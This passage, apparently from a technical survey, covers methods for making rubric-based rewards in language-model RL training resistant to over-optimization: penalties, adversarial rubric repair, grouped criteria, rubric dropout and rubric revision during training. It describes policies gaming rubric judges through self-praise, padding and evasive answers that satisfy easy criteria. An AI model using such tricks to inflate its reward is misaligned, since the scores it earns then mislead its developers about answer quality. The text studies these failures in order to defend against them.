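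The penalty must be larger than the credit gained by the trick. If self-praise misleads the judge into crediting the weight-3 criterion in the earlier rubric, which has weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, a penalty of 2 still leaves the response's score 0.1 higher than it would have been without self-praise. Self-praise lowers the score only if the penalty is above 3. The penalty's wording can stay the same across tasks, but its required size depends on the judge's errors and the other weights.

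A judge may also apply a general criterion badly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one criterion about scope and suitability recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost in training. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failing verdicts that the training judge gave on this criterion, it rated 52.0% of the verdicts on the untrained policy's answers as unwarranted. A large penalty based on such verdicts would punish many good answers.

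Penalties can address only the failures that their author thought of. Rubric Armor, introduced in the section on testing, searches for bad answers that earn full marks. Whenever it finds one, a model revises the criteria to catch the defect. Each criterion must check one thing, contain the facts needed to judge it, and not overlap with the others. The judge then scores the same answer under the revised rubric, which must give it less than full marks. A reviewing model also checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria. The next round of the search targets the revised rubric.

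The program stops after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. It keeps a record of earlier attacks so that a new repair doesn't undo an old one.

Deliberately writing responses that exploit the rubric seems to make the judge more accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on nine sets of response pairs. Its average accuracy was 77.1% with the full method and 72.8% with a version of the method that didn't try to make the responses it wrote exploit the rubric.

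A successful round takes at least six model calls, three for the attack and three for the repair, so seven rounds need about 42 calls per prompt. That is about as many as judging 16 responses per prompt over two or three passes through the data, although Rubric Armor can use a small, inexpensive model for most of its calls. The procedure can be reused across prompts, but the record of attacks starts empty for each one. A defect that affects many prompts therefore has to be found again for each of them, unless a developer notices the pattern and turns it into a general penalty.

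### Comparing the best responses

Adversarial answers reveal flaws that a rubric fails to penalize, but they are less useful for finding what makes an excellent response better than a good one. That distinction matters more as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues refine rubrics to capture it by repeatedly comparing strong answers. They score candidate responses to a prompt with the current rubric and take the top two. GPT-4.1 then identifies what distinguishes these two and adds or rewrites criteria to capture the difference. They rescore all the candidates with the new rubric and repeat the comparison with whichever two now score highest.

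In one medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms received the same score under the original rubric. The refined rubric required answers to recommend urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

Zhang and colleagues used the same training setup as in their medical experiment, described earlier, and varied the number of comparisons and the source of the candidate responses. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" pool of 16 responses per prompt from a wider set of strong models. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the rubric's accuracy in ranking pairs of Qwen3-8B's responses, with ties counted as errors.

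| Rubric | General prompts | Medicine | Finance | Accuracy on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| After comparing 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| After comparing 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| After comparing 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| After comparing 4 great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

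Better candidates and more comparisons both helped in all three fields. GPT-4.1 both refined the rubrics and chose the winners, but scores against expert-written rubrics also rose on HealthBench and PRBench-Finance (from 0.269 to 0.302 on the latter), so the improvement isn't just a product of GPT-4.1's judgments.

These results mostly fit the theory that a scorer's accuracy on the best responses matters most. In the last row, however, a more diverse pool produced better policies even though accuracy on strong pairs was slightly lower. Diverse candidates may reveal faults that pairs from a single model don't contain, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

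In longer training runs, refining the rubrics with only one pair didn't prevent the early peak and decline described earlier. Policies trained on rubrics refined with several diverse pairs kept their win rates and benchmark scores for much longer. Over-optimization still appeared late in training, probably because the policy eventually produces responses unlike those in the candidate pool.

The method requires strong answers to every prompt, and each new prompt requires a new round of comparisons. It adds much less work if a project has already collected such answers for fine-tuning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also ran this method on their nine sets of response pairs, and it averaged 74.0% accuracy. Of the methods they tried, only Rubric Armor scored higher, by about 3 points.

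When GPT-4.1 compares great answers, it often splits a complex criterion into several simpler ones. Each is easier to judge, but if the reward is a sum, the policy can earn it from several simple criteria instead of one difficult one.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. For an urgent medical question, they might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its full weight if the response meets every criterion in it, and nothing otherwise:

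$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

*I_k* is the set of criteria in group *k*, and *W_k* is their total weight. For a desirable criterion, *q_i* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. For a criterion that describes a mistake, *q_i* is 1 if the response avoids the mistake, and *W_k* includes the size of the penalty.

For example, the ibuprofen question might have six criteria with a total weight of 15. The critical one, with a weight of 5, is that the response tells the user not to take ibuprofen without medical advice. The other five are easier to meet and have a weight of 2 each. Two of them are for mentioning ibuprofen's effects on blood pressure and on the kidneys, and these are grouped with the critical criterion. The remaining three are for suggesting rest, water and a quiet room for the headache, and these form a second group.

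| Response | Criteria met | Score as a sum | Score with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user not to take ibuprofen without medical advice and explains both risks | Critical and two easy | 9/15 = 0.60 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Explains both risks and suggests rest, water and a quiet room, but never says whether to take ibuprofen | Five easy | 10/15 = 0.67 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Only tells the user not to take ibuprofen without medical advice | Critical | 5/15 = 0.33 | 0 |

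Summing lets the five easy criteria outweigh the critical one, so the evasive response beats the useful one. Grouping reverses the order, but the evasive response still earns 0.40 for its headache advice because the group scores are still added together. Grouping can also be harsh, since the last response gives the right advice but scores the same as an empty response.

The formula also changes what the policy gains by improving. If criteria are met independently, with probability *p_i* for criterion *i*, then

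$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l}\prod_{j\in I_k,\, j\neq i} p_j$$

so the individual weights within a group no longer matter. Suppose the policy explains each risk 90% of the time but gives the critical advice only 30% of the time. A small increase in the chance of giving the advice is then worth three times as much as the same increase for either explanation. The criterion that the policy most often misses has the most influence on the group's reward.

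Grouping alone can't penalize something that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. In the example, the headache group could fail if the response recommends naproxen, which carries much the same risks as ibuprofen. If the clause only subtracted points, a response could make up the loss by adding more advice.

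DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the groups and clauses once, before training. The judge then read each group as one criterion and returned one verdict per group. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B in medicine, averaged over three runs, with the untrained policy and the ordinary sum for comparison.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
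| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with all criteria in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |
| ProRubric plus the criterion on scope and suitability | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

ProRubric scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, both higher than the sum. But its appropriateness was 17 points below the untrained policy's 54.1, and its responses were more than three times as long. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the sum and 62.5 before training.

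On the prompt "My baby has a fever", the ProRubric policy's reply was about half as long as the additive policy's and met both consensus criteria. Judge models given no rubric produced conflicting results when they compared the ProRubric policy's medical answers overall with the untrained policy's. Excluding ties and inconsistent choices, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained policy's answer in 33.1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80.2%.

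The all-or-nothing rule doesn't appear to be essential. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did the single overall rating described earlier. A medical developer could therefore get most of the benefit by having the judge give one rating, without creating any groups. ProRubric has the advantage of recording which group failed. It also did better in science, recovering 7.5 of the 11.2 points of appropriateness lost under the sum, while an overall rating recovered at most 3.2. However, its coverage in science was lower than the sum's, at 61.1 compared with 62.9 on ResearchQA. In dialogue it removed almost all of the loss, and in writing it improved on the sum's gain by 8.3 points.

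Grouping also makes judging harder. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often credit a compound criterion when the response meets only part of it, and a ProRubric group is a long compound criterion. In the answer-editing test, partly satisfying a criterion raised the ProRubric reward by 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the sum. A developer could instead collect a separate verdict on each criterion and combine them in software, but then a response would lose the credit for a whole group if the judge wrongly failed it on one criterion. If a group had six criteria and the judge had an independent 3% chance of making that error on each, a perfect response would fail the group 17% of the time.

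The judge returns at most five verdicts per response instead of 20 to 30, which may save time, though the researchers didn't measure how much time or compute training took. The instructions for creating groups are reusable, but each set of groups applies to only one prompt.

### Leaving out criteria at random

A rubric with revised content still gives the policy the same target at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a remedy, Rubric Dropout, in the experiments described earlier. It leaves out a random share *f* of the criteria at each step but always keeps at least three.

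The program has to score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with each other. In the earlier example, the criteria have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and response A meets the first two. If the program leaves out the weight-4 criterion, A scores 3/6 = 0.5. If it leaves out the weight-1 criterion instead, A scores 7/9 = 0.78. Two identical copies of A scored on different selections would get different advantages, so the policy would learn from a difference that comes only from the random selection.

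With a shared selection, the maximum possible score is the same for the whole group, so dividing by it doesn't change GRPO's advantages. If the program leaves out the weight-4 criterion for everyone, response D's false credit on it has no effect, whereas with the full rubric that credit reversed three of the four updates. The disadvantage is that response C gets a perfect score at this step despite failing the most important criterion.

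Dropout doesn't remove a bad incentive on average. If the program leaves out each criterion independently with probability *f*, and *δ_j* is a response's verdict on criterion *j* minus the group's average verdict, the response's unstandardized advantage *u* has

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_j w_j\delta_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u) = f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\delta_j^2$$

Suppose two responses are each 4 points above average, the first because of a single criterion and the second because it gains 1 point on each of four criteria. At *f* = 0.5, both have an expected advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Learning from a single heavily weighted criterion is therefore noisier. Yang, Guo and colleagues think this noise may slow the policy's progress toward a shortcut.

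Leaving out about half the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's late reference score by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Leaving out 60% lowered the medicine score by 0.5 points, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

The medical gain is less certain than the scientific one. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran the medical setting twice with Qwen3-4B and 50% dropout, and the late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The same policy scored 23.2% without dropout, so the second run showed no benefit. The two runs had the same settings but differed by about 3 points, which is more than the 8-billion-parameter policy gained in medicine.

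Training with dropout still needs a good stopping rule. In medicine, the peak score was 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it, both higher than the late average of 30.1% with dropout. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points with the full rubric. The gap between the two policies persisted when Yang, Guo and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the decline by a few hundred steps.

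Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria check for the same thing and the program drops each with probability 0.5, both are absent in only a quarter of steps. Block Dropout finds criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so both are absent in half of the steps. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the late score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science, again in single runs.

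Rubric Dropout suits reusable scorers well because it needs no additional judge calls, leaves the rubric unchanged, and lets the developer keep recording the full-rubric score. A rubric with an essential safety criterion needs more care, since dropout would also remove that criterion from many updates. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria but haven't tested this.

### Rewriting criteria during training

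Random selection varies the target but doesn't adapt to the policy's mistakes. Other methods, such as OnlineRubrics, add new criteria as those mistakes appear. DR Tulu (2025), a model for writing long research reports, was also trained with rubrics that changed during training. Fan and Yoon describe EvoRubric (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) as training the rubric generator along with the policy.

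MetaRubric keeps the rubric fixed for a stage of training and updates it between stages. It first changes the weights. It places criteria of similar importance in a group and gives more weight to groups that the policy misses more often than average. If *L* is a group's error rate, *L̄* is the average error rate and *η* is the step size, the rule is

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(L-\bar L), \qquad w = \omega\, e^{\tau}$$

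where *ω* is the original weight and *τ* starts at 0. With *η* = 1, a group that the policy misses 60% of the time, compared with an average of 40%, gains about 22% in weight. Limits on *τ* prevent an optional detail from outweighing an essential requirement.

A model then proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric accepts a revision only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate responses and a reviewing model confirms that the requirement is still the same. Without these checks, criteria rewritten from the policy's own responses could drift toward whatever the policy already does. During training on HealthBench, MetaRubric revised 45.2% of the criteria.

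The ablation described earlier suggests that these revisions account for much of MetaRubric's gain. But a revised rubric may not be better for the next project. When Fan and Yoon trained a new Qwen3-4B policy using only the final rubric, it scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained policy's 8.83 and well below the 13.02 achieved with MetaRubric's changing rubric. On a dental imaging test, the final rubric recovered only 20.7% of the method's gain. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria emphasized late in training suit a policy that has already learned the earlier ones. If so, developers can reuse the procedure for revising the rubric, but they have to repeat it in each run.

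Changing the scorer also makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare. A response that earns 9 of 15 points scores 0.60. If the next stage adds a weight-5 criterion that the response doesn't meet, the same response scores 9/20 = 0.45, even though the policy hasn't become worse. A later score of 0.50 wouldn't mean that the policy was worse than before the change, either. To compare stages, the developer should save each version of the rubric and keep scoring responses to the monitoring prompts with the original one. Rescoring some old responses with each new version shows how much of the change in score comes from the rubric.

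### KL penalties, early stopping and several judges

A KL penalty works better with a better reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared ProRubric with the weighted sum at a KL coefficient of 0.04. Both gave coverage of 28.4, but appropriateness was 53.6 with ProRubric, almost the untrained policy's level, and 49.3 with the sum. The team had predicted a lead of at least 5 points in appropriateness, slightly more than the 4.3 they found. At a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric gave coverage of 30.5 and appropriateness of 48.0. None of these policies gained as much coverage as ProRubric did without a penalty, so developers still have to trade coverage against appropriateness.

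Early stopping takes little extra work and leaves the scorer reusable, but it helps only if the policy improves before it declines. In the repeated medical runs described earlier, most of the drop in appropriateness under the weighted sum came in the first 50 steps. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 and fell to 35.3 by step 300. Stopping early would therefore preserve much more appropriateness with ProRubric than with the weighted sum.

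Using several judges can remove errors that they don't share. If three judges each give false credit on 15% of failed criteria, all three do so on only about 0.3% if their errors are independent, compared with 15% if they make the same mistakes. Real judges probably fall somewhere in between, because Mahmoud and colleagues found the same types of error in both a weak judge and a strong one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles of preference-trained reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, though that result may not carry over exactly to rubric judges. Three judges also cost about three times as much as one, and they can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things, because they would all be applying it correctly.

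| Fault | Remedy | Evidence | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives false credit | Stronger judge | About 60% more improvement on HealthBench in medical runs | Higher cost; rubric faults remain |
| Judge credits missing content | MetaRubric's evidence checks | Removing them cost 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard | With a frozen rubric, the checks didn't beat ordinary GRPO |
| Rubric permits known tricks or padding | Penalties and general criteria | One added criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 | New tricks, and good answers that the judge wrongly fails |
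| Rubric omits requirements | Rubric Armor's attacks and repairs | Accuracy on response pairs rose from 70.1% to 77.1% | Defects that the attacking model doesn't recognize |
| Rubric can't separate excellent answers from good ones | Repeated comparison of the two best responses | Medical win rate rose from 21.7% to 34.4% | Over-optimization still occurs late in long runs |
| Easy criteria make up for a critical one | ProRubric's groups and failure clauses | Coverage of 35.0 and appropriateness of 36.8, against 32.1 and 26.0 for the sum | Appropriateness remains below the untrained 54.1; groups still add up |
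| Target never changes | Rubric Dropout | Late gains of 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science at 8B | Quality still falls after the peak; repeated runs differ |
| Rubric doesn't reflect the policy's new mistakes | Revision during training | Freezing MetaRubric's rubric cost 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard | Scores lose comparability; the final rubric worked poorly for a new policy |
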